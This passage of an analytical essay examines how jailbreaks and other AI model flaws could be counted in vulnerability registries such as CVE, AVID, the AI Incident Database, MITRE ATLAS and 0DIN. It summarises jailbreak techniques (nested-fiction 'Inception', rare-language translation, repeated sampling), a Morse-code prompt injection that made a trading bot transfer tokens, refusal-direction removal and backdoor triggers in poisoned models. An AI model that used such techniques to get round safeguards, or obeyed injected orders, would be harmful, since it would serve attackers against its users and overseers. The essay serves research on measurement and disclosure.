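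The choice of unit also affected the comparison between the two tools. AFLFast found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, but the difference in bugs found was not quite significant (p = 0.066). Klees and colleagues therefore recommend testing fuzzers against known bugs, and *SoK* repeats their advice not to rely on routes or stack hashes.

Counting jailbreaks by prompt is like counting crashes. Grouping them by wording is closer to stack hashing. It could overcount, because four wordings may exploit one weakness, or undercount, because two prompts that look alike may work for different reasons. Grouping them by repair, the method that gave the right answer for cxxfilt, is harder to do for a model.

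### What counts as a separate fix?

The CVE program's test of independent fixability can give several counts for the same jailbreak. Suppose Alder adds a filter that recognises the first of the researcher's four wordings. The other three still work, which suggests that each model has four flaws. But Alder could also block one prompt and leave the other 199 working, and by that reasoning each model has 200 flaws.

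If Alder retrains its models instead, all four wordings might stop working at once, along with several unrelated techniques. By the same test, they would then all seem to exploit a single flaw, broader than what the researcher reported.

This problem is smaller for ordinary software because programmers can usually tell a repair from a workaround. Nobody would call Quillon repaired if it only rejected one damaged file, since changing a byte in the file would make the program crash again. A filter that blocks one wording of a jailbreak has a similar weakness. Developers block exact wordings that circulate widely, but the idea behind them often still works in a new form, so Timm and colleagues rewrote the published jailbreaks they collected.

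A filter can also be a real repair if it recognises the forbidden content in any wording. The model would still produce that content without the filter, but the chatbot's users would no longer get it. Someone counting flaws in the product could then close the entry, but not someone counting flaws in the model.

When a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program's rules let a CNA either assign a new ID to the remaining insecurity or keep using the old one (rule 4.2.8). For jailbreaks, this choice could determine most of the total. If Alder blocked one wording a month and the researcher found a replacement each time, the technique could receive a dozen new IDs in a year or none.

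Retraining causes the opposite difficulty, because a new release can change many behaviours at once. The expert variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had a similar or higher number than Grok 4.3. An outsider cannot tell whether one change stopped all ten biology jailbreaks or several changes did. The cause may also lie outside the model, since Grok 4.5's service blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer them.

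For the invented example, the CVE rules for doubtful cases favour one ID per model, each covering all four wordings, which makes three in total. But if Alder had made Alder Small by compressing Alder Large, a CNA could argue that the two models share the faulty part and need only one ID between them.

### Models that change without a version number

Klees and colleagues could group crashes by the repair that fixed them because every old version of cxxfilt was still available. Outsiders can't test old versions of a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, and they often have no version number to cite. CVE records can identify an affected product by date instead, but the date shows only when somebody tested the chatbot, and the developer may have changed it the next day.

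Suppose the researcher gets a jailbreak to work on Birch on Monday, but it fails on Friday. The developer may have retrained the model, added a filter or changed the instructions it receives before each conversation. Or nothing may have changed. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) note in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that GPT-4's answers varied even at the setting meant to remove this randomness. Filters can vary too. In the FAR.AI tests, some services blocked a request on one run and let it through on another.

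A few failed attempts at a jailbreak are therefore poor evidence that the developer has fixed it. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. The researcher would need to make 149 attempts before the chance of them all failing dropped below 5%, and the developer might change the chatbot again before the test was over.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, do not have this problem. A researcher could keep every release, run a collection of jailbreaks on each, and group those that stop working in the same release, much as the cxxfilt study did. But the groups would probably be too large. When one update to cxxfilt contained several repairs, the researchers could separate them by reading the code. Retraining changes a very large number of weights at once, and there is no list of individual repairs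 to read.

### How many attempts should a jailbreak get?

An input that crashes Quillon once will normally crash it every time, so the maintainer can confirm the report with one test. Many jailbreaks work only sometimes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For a jailbreak that works 2% of the time, the chance is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100.

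Whether this jailbreak counts as an entry depends on how many attempts the registry allows. If an entry must be more likely than not to succeed, the jailbreak qualifies with 35 attempts but not with 34. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same point about published success rates, many of which count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. By that measure, an attack that works 1% of the time has a success rate of about 60% when allowed 90 attempts.

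The calculation also assumes that all requests are equally hard. Suppose the 2% is an average, and the jailbreak works 4% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, it will have succeeded at least once on about 49% of the requests, instead of 87%. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate on the first attempt can therefore have very different success rates after 100 attempts.

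Researchers disagree about how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of failure on any one request falls exponentially, but the average over many requests often falls much more slowly, following a power law, because some requests are very hard. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the overall success rate follows a clean power law, and attributes a later speed-up reported by others to the limited size of their datasets. A registry would do better to test a jailbreak with the full number of attempts than to extrapolate from a few.

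Even a plain request can get a harmful answer if it is repeated enough times. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a model as complying with a request if at least one answer was harmful. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. These 17 cases fit the definition of a jailbreak, although the user only repeated a request.

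Whether a jailbreak counts also depends on how a researcher combines the attempts. Angell and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt and had another AI model score each response from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). They defined a jailbreak's strength as the average score and its success as the highest score. If one response scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.1 but the success is 1. A registry with a threshold of 0.5 would list this jailbreak if it used success but not if it used strength.

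Someone also has to decide which responses are harmful. Angell and colleagues found that weaker AI judges often count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing dangerous. The FAR.AI judges tended to make the opposite error. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, they missed 23.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones.

Such errors can change whether a jailbreak is counted. If those error rates applied throughout, a jailbreak that really worked on 80% of requests would score about 62%, below the 75% that FAR.AI required. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The totals of 63 and 18 may therefore be too low as counts of variants, though probably too high as counts of distinct weaknesses.

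Judging reliably whether a jailbreak works also takes many tests. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 103 samples to confirm that a jailbreak works on more than 75% of requests. With that many samples, a jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, and one that works on 85% has an 80% chance.

### Do jailbreaks share a cause?

In principle, the best unit to count would be the underlying cause, since that is roughly what a CVE ID identifies in ordinary software. Recent research has looked for such causes by testing whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another, and by examining what happens inside a model when a jailbreak works.

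Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to every model. They also compared the models' representations of text, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they recorded which other prompts had the closest representations in each model. Two models counted as similar if these closest prompts tended to be the same in both.

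A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another well if the two models were similar. No highly similar pair had poor transfer. Transfer varied among less similar pairs, some of which also shared strong jailbreaks. The relationship between similarity and transfer was closer among the larger models.

Something else, such as similar safety training, could have explained this correlation, so the researchers changed the similarity themselves. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless questions. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated.

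The imitating model was never trained on the other's answers to harmful requests, so it probably did not copy a gap in the other's refusals. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text. Models can therefore share a weakness without sharing code or weights, which the CVE rule on shared code does not account for. In the invented example, the technique might exploit one weakness common to all three chatbots, even though two companies built them.

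Jailbreaks may still have different causes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) compared attack methods rather than models, applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests on five open-weight models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods they had seen in training, and more than 80% of the time for three of the models.

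The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and trained the probes with each one left out in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and often worse than chance, but they did better on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through distinct internal mechanisms.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a probe might fail on a new method because it had learned superficial features of the old ones. But the probes had learned something relevant, because the researchers could use them to alter a model's internal state and nearly double the share of harmful requests it answered, or reduce that share.

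The two studies are compatible because one compares models and the other compares techniques. Similar models may share a weakness, and a single model may have several. Counting by cause would therefore merge some entries for different models but keep the entries for some techniques separate. Neither study shows how many causes there are, so the table's last row remains unknown.

Other work suggests that successful jailbreaks have a stage in common. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in several open models depends on a single direction in the internal state, and that removing it makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks clustered in one region in a later layer, while the results in an early layer were more mixed.

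Even so, jailbreaks may not all be the same flaw, because several weaknesses in a model might lead to the same failure to refuse. Klees and colleagues give a similar example from ordinary software. A faulty function damages a piece of text, and the program crashes later in a different function that has no fault of its own. If a second faulty function damaged the text in the same way, the crashes would look identical but would need two repairs.

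### Counting techniques

On current evidence, the most useful unit to count is one technique on one model. Prompts are too easy to reword, only the developer can see what it fixed, and nobody can yet count the underlying causes. A technique also tends to keep working after the developer blocks a particular prompt. Counting each model separately avoids assuming an unproven common cause, although it counts a shared weakness more than once.

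Counting flaws by technique requires an agreed list of techniques, which does not exist. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, searched 932 papers for attacks on language models in use and found 6,366 mentions. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 attacks. The researchers sorted these into a catalogue with 507 entries, but 106 were for attacks that none of the papers mentioned.

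One method, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply, had 29 different names. To merge the names, the researchers had to put together more than 50 groups of variants by hand, because some attacks with similar names were different. The catalogue is also uneven, with a single entry for altered images covering 126 attacks that the researchers had counted separately.

The total depends on the catalogue. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts jailbreaks that use a single message into 17 mechanisms, whereas Iyer and colleagues have 316 entries for jailbreaks of all kinds. Part of the difference is scope, but cataloguers also choose how much each entry covers. Mann and Christey had to make a similar choice for CVE.

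Many jailbreaks combine several techniques, which makes them hard to catalogue. The MLCommons benchmark assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism, which an experiment can help identify. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of variants with and without each building block. Some blocks helped on both Grok and Gemini in every field, while others helped only in certain cases. A jailbreak that works just as well without its false appeal to authority should not count as an example of that technique.

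### Poisoned models

A poisoned model is the clearest case of a model-level flaw that can be counted. Suppose a small green square is the hidden mark that fools a poisoned image classifier. Anyone with the weights can test the same pictures with and without the square. The flaw belongs to a particular file, as NVIDIA accepts, so every unchanged copy has the same flaw and can share one ID.

The independently fixable test also works better here. If the attacker used one batch of false training examples for the green square and another for a red circle, there are two flaws, because the developer could remove either batch and retrain the classifier, and the other mark would still fool it. If squares of several sizes and shades fool the classifier because of the same batch, they are one flaw, however many pictures a researcher can produce.

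The flaws in some poisoned models will still be hard to count. A researcher who finds the green square may not know about the red circle, and may have no access to the training data. Other developers may also adapt the poisoned model for their own products and would have to test whether the flaw survived.

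## What other registries of AI flaws exist, and what do they count?

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, lists failures of general-purpose AI systems. The AI Incident Database lists events in which AI systems helped cause harm. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bug bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and similar findings.

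The registries' totals are not comparable, because flaws, incidents and techniques are different things. A flaw is a weakness that could let something go wrong, such as an assistant's tendency to obey orders hidden in emails. An incident is an event in which something went wrong, such as that assistant sending a company's contracts to a thief. A technique is a way to cause the incident, in this example by hiding an order in an email.

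One flaw can lead to many incidents or to none, and one technique can work on many products. Some incidents involve no flaw. Atherton and McGregor (2026) point out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that a scammer can misuse a deepfake tool that works as its makers intended.

### One theft, five kinds of entry

On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly sent a Morse code prompt that got a trading bot linked to the Grok chatbot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 1556 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It qualifies because there was a specific event and a loss.

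The same theft could lead to entries in the other registries. ATLAS could use it as a case study of prompt injection, and would need to add a technique only if the method was new. AVID could add a report on how a particular model handles orders in Morse code. It already had a similar report, AVID-2026-R0146, for a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 in February.

0DIN might have paid a researcher who found the problem before the thief did and reported it privately. Its terms cover prompt injections that make an application do something unauthorised. A CNA could also assign the flaw a CVE ID if it decided that the bot had failed to check who was giving it orders.

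If the thief sent the same message to a second bot of the same kind and robbed someone else, the AI Incident Database could record another incident, but ATLAS would have no new technique to add and CVE would have no new flaw. If the developer had repaired the bot in April, there would have been a flaw but no incident.

### Who submits, and who checks?

| | AVID | AI Incident Database | MITRE ATLAS | 0DIN |
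|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | A documented failure or test result | A harmful or nearly harmful event | An attack technique, with case studies listed separately | A finding that qualifies for payment |
| Who may submit | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone may propose an entry | Adults with no ties to Mozilla or the vendor |
| Who checks | AVID's curators | The database's editors | MITRE | 0DIN's staff |
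| Severity | Optional CVSS score | No score, only a minimum of harm | No score, only a level of evidence | Four tiers, linked to payment |
| Duplicates | Separate reports, which a vulnerability record may group | Later reports join the existing incident | One technique covers all its uses | Reporters share the payment or credit |

Of the four, 0DIN's check is closest to the confirmation that Schloegel and colleagues looked for in CVE records. According to its programme terms, updated in October 2026, 0DIN's staff try to establish within two weeks whether a finding is valid and what it could do. The flaw must be unreported and affect the latest generation of a commonly used model. However, 0DIN both judges and buys the reports, whereas Schloegel and colleagues looked for the maintainer's opinion.

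The editors of the AI Incident Database record public allegations of harm without trying to establish the truth of every claim. They require at least one source that supports the date, the system, the mechanism and the harm. They exclude harm that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, such as an AI company leaking employees' data through an ordinary error in access controls.

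AVID's curators vet submissions, according to *Introduction*, an older page of its documentation. *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar's post about the database's relaunch, describes a new tool that uses AI agents to turn a single web address into a report ready for submission. The tool makes submitting much easier by removing a long form that had put people off, but it could also add to the curators' work, as AI-written reports have done for software maintainers.

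In October 2024 MITRE added an incident-sharing service to ATLAS, describing it as a way to improve collective defence (MITRE, 2024). Anyone may report an attack on an AI system or an accident involving one, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. MITRE considers each submitter's organisation for membership in that group. Companies might report more openly this way, but outsiders cannot count the reports.

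### Eighty-eight reports on one model

AVID's report IDs for 2025 stop at R0035, while those for 2026 had reached R0709 by 17 March, according to its *Database* page. Much of the increase comes from garak, a program that tests models with sets of prepared attacks called probes. AVID gives each probe on each model its own report, so the Kimi model alone has 88 reports. Fifteen of these cover ways of encoding text, including Morse code, Braille and hexadecimal numbers.

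AVID classes these reports as "measurements", meaning test results with data and a metric. It has a separate class, "detection", for measurements that pass a threshold or a statistical test. A measurement has no minimum failure rate, so 88 measurements do not amount to 88 flaws.

AVID counts some techniques once per model and others once for a whole group of models. For example, a jailbreak that asks a chatbot to act as a fortune cookie simulator has one report covering several models. At least 93 of the 2026 reports describe flaws that already have CVE IDs, so adding AVID's total to a CVE total would count those flaws twice.

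AVID's founders had planned for this problem. They intended a "report" to describe one occurrence and a "vulnerability" to group reports of the same recurring failure. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a vulnerability record for gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased. The record groups two reports that measured the bias in separate contexts, with different metrics and data.

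AVID has 39 vulnerability records, and the newest have IDs dated 2023. Majumdar explains that AVID has stopped adding them because the community has not agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability. The old records show how loosely people used the term. One describes a security robot falling into a fountain, which would now count as an incident rather than a vulnerability.

### Why more incidents can mean more research

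*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists CVE as one of the models for the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 750 incidents. The database's incident IDs had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. It added 148 of those IDs from May to July, 36% more than the 109 that the *AI Incident Roundup* reported for February to April.

Atherton warns against reading such changes as a trend in harm. During the summer quarter, Atherton found manipulated videos about Kosovo's election and then went back through the country's local news. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. CVE totals were affected in a similar way when Linux became a CNA.

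Few of the incidents involve the kind of flaw that CVE covers. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group in the summer quarter, with 27 incidents. Only 11 concerned AI agents, cybersecurity or the misuse of operational systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found a similar gap when it compared AI companies' policies with 320 incidents and with academic papers. The companies and academics mostly dealt with technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful content.

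A list's size also depends on how incidents enter it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor, which draws on news articles, showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 (OECD). This is almost twelve times the highest ID in the AI Incident Database at the end of July, partly because the monitor also counts hazards, which have not yet caused harm.

The ATLAS total depends on how finely MITRE divides the techniques. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for November 2025. An undated page from EC-Council, a training company, gives a total of 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques.

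ATLAS has since gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies from the project phase that ended in April, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. MITRE now publishes updates every month. A new technique in ATLAS may be a newly invented attack or an old one that MITRE has split in two.

0DIN gives only indirect signs of its size. It advertises a filter trained on "thousands of human-verified attacks" from the bounty programme and a scanner with more than 450 active probes. Neither number is a count of separate flaws. 0DIN publishes a model flaw only after deciding that it no longer materially affects mainstream models. Its public list therefore leaves out the jailbreaks that still work well, which matter most to anyone choosing a model today.

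### Rating a jailbreak

0DIN pays more for flaws it considers more severe. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. For flaws in applications, the severity rating depends on what the attacker can do: reading data without permission starts at low to medium, changing data at medium to high, and running commands at high to severe. The rewards reflect the possible damage, but they also have to attract researchers, so they measure risk imperfectly.

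0DIN also developed the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which it describes as a "CVSS-like scoring system" for jailbreak tactics. A tactic scores higher if it works on more models from more suppliers, if it can serve more forbidden purposes, and if the answers are closer to what the attacker wanted. In the earlier example, a fiction jailbreak that worked on both Alder's models and Birch would get a higher score instead of a second entry.

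The other registries mostly don't use scores. ATLAS labels each technique with the strength of the evidence for it, and the lowest level, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research setting. The label indicates whether a threat is real but not how much harm it could do.

The AI Incident Database counts as incidents only events that caused or nearly caused harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power has nearly caused harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually has not. The editors normally exclude benchmark failures and demonstrations of attacks that hurt nobody. They class a paper about a theoretical attack as an "issue", a possible harm that has not yet occurred, and give it no incident ID. A researcher who finds 600 successful prompts in a laboratory would therefore add nothing to the incident count.

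### Who has a reason to merge duplicates?

Unlike MITRE, 0DIN could lose money by counting one flaw twice, and its terms limit the loss. If several people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split one bounty, with some extra for a better report. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter gets the full amount, the second gets 50%, the third gets 20% and the rest get only credit. 0DIN therefore pays at most 1.7 times the bounty for a low-severity flaw.

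This gives 0DIN a good reason to look for duplicates. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because presenting one jailbreak as three may earn them three bounties. The terms don't define when two jailbreaks are the same, so 0DIN's staff have to decide.

The AI Incident Database has clearer counting rules, because events are easier to tell apart than jailbreaks. It adds a later article, lawsuit or official investigation to the existing incident as another report. In May 2026 the database's director put the number of reports at 6,173, or about four for each incident (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms can be recorded as a "variant" of the existing incident.

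Even these rules leave room for judgment. Editors may list a whole disinformation campaign as one incident and a single video from it as another, if both records would be useful. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post or target just to raise the count.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

Each of these registries depends on voluntary reports. Researchers often have nowhere else to report flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and that many of the policies that did exist excluded jailbreaks. Of those policies, 27% accepted jailbreak reports, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it.

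*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report in which researchers would identify the system and its version, describe the flaw and name the policy it violates. AI companies would accept these reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected.

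The centre would address a problem that seldom arises with CVE. A crash in Quillon concerns one maintainer, but a jailbreak that works on Alder's chatbots may also work on Birch's, and the researcher may not have tested them all. The main benefit for counting would be that one report could name several models. The proposal alone would not settle whether two reports describe the same flaw.

US Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act of 2024, which would have extended the existing system. It would have required NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the National Vulnerability Database, and required CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to update the CVE program to cover them. It would also have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents, based on voluntary reports. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January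 2025.

The White House took up part of the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It recommends an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks would exchange warnings about threats. It also encourages sharing known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. The centre had not yet been set up in January 2026, and *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), a blog post by the security company Palo Alto Networks, urged the industry to help shape it. Such centres usually share information among their members, so this one may not produce a public count either.

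*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a government agency to investigate incidents. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. They cover only incidents, so a jailbreak that has harmed nobody would rarely have to be reported.

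### A separate registry or a larger CVE list?

People who want to extend CVE can point to the companies' scanners and the hundreds of CNAs that already use CVE IDs. Palo Alto Networks argues that using this infrastructure is the fastest way to get new AI standards accepted. A new registry would have to persuade all those companies to check another list. It would also bring back the inconsistent naming that CVE was meant to end.

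Palo Alto Networks wants CVE to include harmful objects such as poisoned datasets and models with hidden backdoors, which it considers outside the program's traditional scope. The current rules already allow some of this, since a CNA may treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability. A poisoned dataset that nobody has yet used to train a model is harder to fit under those rules.

Another argument, which Piao and colleagues describe without endorsing, is that AI needs no list of its own because flaws can be judged by their outcomes. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. This works well for application-level flaws such as GitLab's, but is of little help with a chatbot that gives biased advice or explains how to make a poison.

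Those cases are the main reason for a separate registry. AVID accepts ethical and performance failures as well as security problems, including failures that nobody caused on purpose. A separate registry could also record a success rate and a test date, which are necessary for describing a jailbreak but usually not a crash. It would not depend on CNAs like OpenAI, whose CVE policy excludes jailbreaks.

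Adding jailbreaks to CVE could also overload the system further. NIST already leaves most new records without its own analysis. If CNAs assigned an ID to every jailbreak prompt that worked, a single researcher with a scanner could submit thousands of them.

AVID's experience weakens the case for using a separate registry to get a reliable count. AVID was free to choose its own definition of a vulnerability, yet it stopped creating vulnerability records because people could not agree on one. Its reports are useful for learning how a particular model did on a particular test, but their number depends mostly on which scans AVID imports.

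Extending CVE is the better choice for application-level flaws, because the records already exist and customers can act on them. A separate registry would be more useful for model-level flaws, and it could work alongside CVE. AVID's software can already import CVE records and ATLAS case studies, so one entry could link a flaw to its CVE ID and to the technique that exploits it.

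## Would a registry inflate or clarify published results on jailbreaks?

Papers on jailbreaks rarely list numbered flaws. Most report an attack success rate, which is often too high and hard to compare between papers. A registry would give researchers a second figure to report, the number of IDs they obtained. Whether that figure would be more reliable depends on who assigns the IDs and what people gain by reporting jailbreaks.

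### How papers report jailbreaks now

To measure how well an attack works, a researcher takes a fixed set of forbidden requests, applies the attack to each one and sends the altered requests to a model. A judge then decides which answers count as successes. Human judges are slow and expensive, so many papers use automatic ones. The crudest kind searches for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any answer without them as a success. Others are language models given written instructions, or smaller models trained for the task. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 prominent jailbreak papers and found that phrase searches were the most common method and the most error-prone.

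Such a judge can give a useless attack a high score. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. As an example, the original paper printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to give instructions for a bomb. The full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and those about bombs contained nothing an attacker could use.

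Souly and colleagues built a judge called StrongREJECT that scores a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. They compared its scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A phrase search overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The phrase search also ranked the 17 jailbreak methods partly backwards (a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking). One reason is that jailbreaks often make a model less capable as well as more compliant, so it answers badly.

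Results still depend heavily on the judge. In 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 requests and three judges. These are the combined success rates for three of the attacks:

| Attack | Phrase search | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
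| DeepInception (layers of science fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks with two of the judges and last with the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. The classifier scored translation far higher than the language model did, and DeepInception far lower.

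Even the text a judge receives can change its scores. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, which is unrelated to the fuzzing review, describes a judge whose scores for the same saved answers differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending only on whether it saw the original harmful request or the disguised version.

Some judges are much better than others. Mu (2026) tested six of them in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, using two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and checks whether the answer covers them. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other.

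The weakest results in Mu's study show why a registry would need more accurate judgments than a success rate does. In one set of 330 answers, people considered 73 successful. Mu's figures imply that a judge called JailbreakBench flagged about 85 as successful, and that people agreed with about 55 of those. The resulting success rate of 26% was close to the human figure of 22%, because the answers the judge missed partly offset its false alarms. But if each flagged answer became a registry entry, about 30 of the 85 entries would be wrong.

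*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is less encouraging about automatic judges. People checked 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper mistakenly gives that count as 78%.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance.

These were hard cases, since the first judge had already removed most refusals. But that cannot fully explain the gap, because one of Mu's sets also left out refusals. Repeated attempts are probably another reason, since each one gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer. If a judge wrongly flags 3.9% of harmless answers, as JADES did on the harder set, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000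 attempts at a request and picks the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved it from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest.

Using the same judge for every model does not make a comparison fair either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected measured success rate as tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If t is 76% and f is 16% for the first model, but t is 90% and f is 30% for the second, their measured rates will be 46% and 60%, although the two models are equally safe.

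Test sets cause similar problems. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, were for instructions to make a bomb. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a different set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of these 160 requests without any jailbreak.

Huang and colleagues built a stricter set of requests, most of which all the tested models refused, and wrote a checklist of what a useful answer to each would contain. The best of ten jailbreak methods scored about 30%, although earlier reported success rates for some of them were more than 90%. The two figures measure different things, because the checklist gives partial credit. An answer that covers two of four points scores 50%, whereas most judges would call it either a success or a failure.

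Some papers also compare attacks that were allowed different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which a method of varying a model's settings had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an older attack. The new method could choose from 392 answers to each request, while the older attack had one. In their own experiment, they sent each plain request to a Llama 2 model 50 times and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model and requests, with about 50 attempts and a slightly different judge.

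### No ID count to inflate yet

Schloegel and colleagues also used software to sort papers from the four leading security conferences by topic, based on their abstracts, and estimated how often papers on each topic mention CVEs.

| Topic | Papers | CVEs mentioned per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 104 | 7.6 |
| Flaws in processor design | 59 | 1.5 |
| Browser security | 100 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial machine learning and backdoors | 101 | 0.05 |
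| Differential privacy | 66 | 0 |

The 101 papers on adversarial machine learning contain about five CVE mentions in total. Schloegel and colleagues counted every CVE in a paper, including old bugs used only for testing. Their data stop in 2024 and leave out machine learning conferences, where many jailbreak papers appear. But fuzzing papers mention about 150 times as many CVEs, so these limits are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

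A jailbreak registry would give researchers a new way to compete, because they could inflate the number of IDs their findings receive. But they can already inflate the success rates they report, so the registry should be compared with those rates rather than with an accurate measure.

### How a registry could inflate results

The main danger is that jailbreak variants take almost no effort to produce. FAR.AI's building blocks for jailbreaks combine into more than 100 million variants. If a registry gave every working prompt an ID, researchers could report as many entries as they liked.

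Old techniques can also return under new names. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies disclose flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note that describes a jailbreak its reporter had named "Inception". A user asks a chatbot to imagine a fictional scene, and then a second scene inside it where the safeguards do not apply. This sounds much like DeepInception, a method that researchers published in 2023, but the note does not mention it. If both had IDs, readers might assume they were different flaws.

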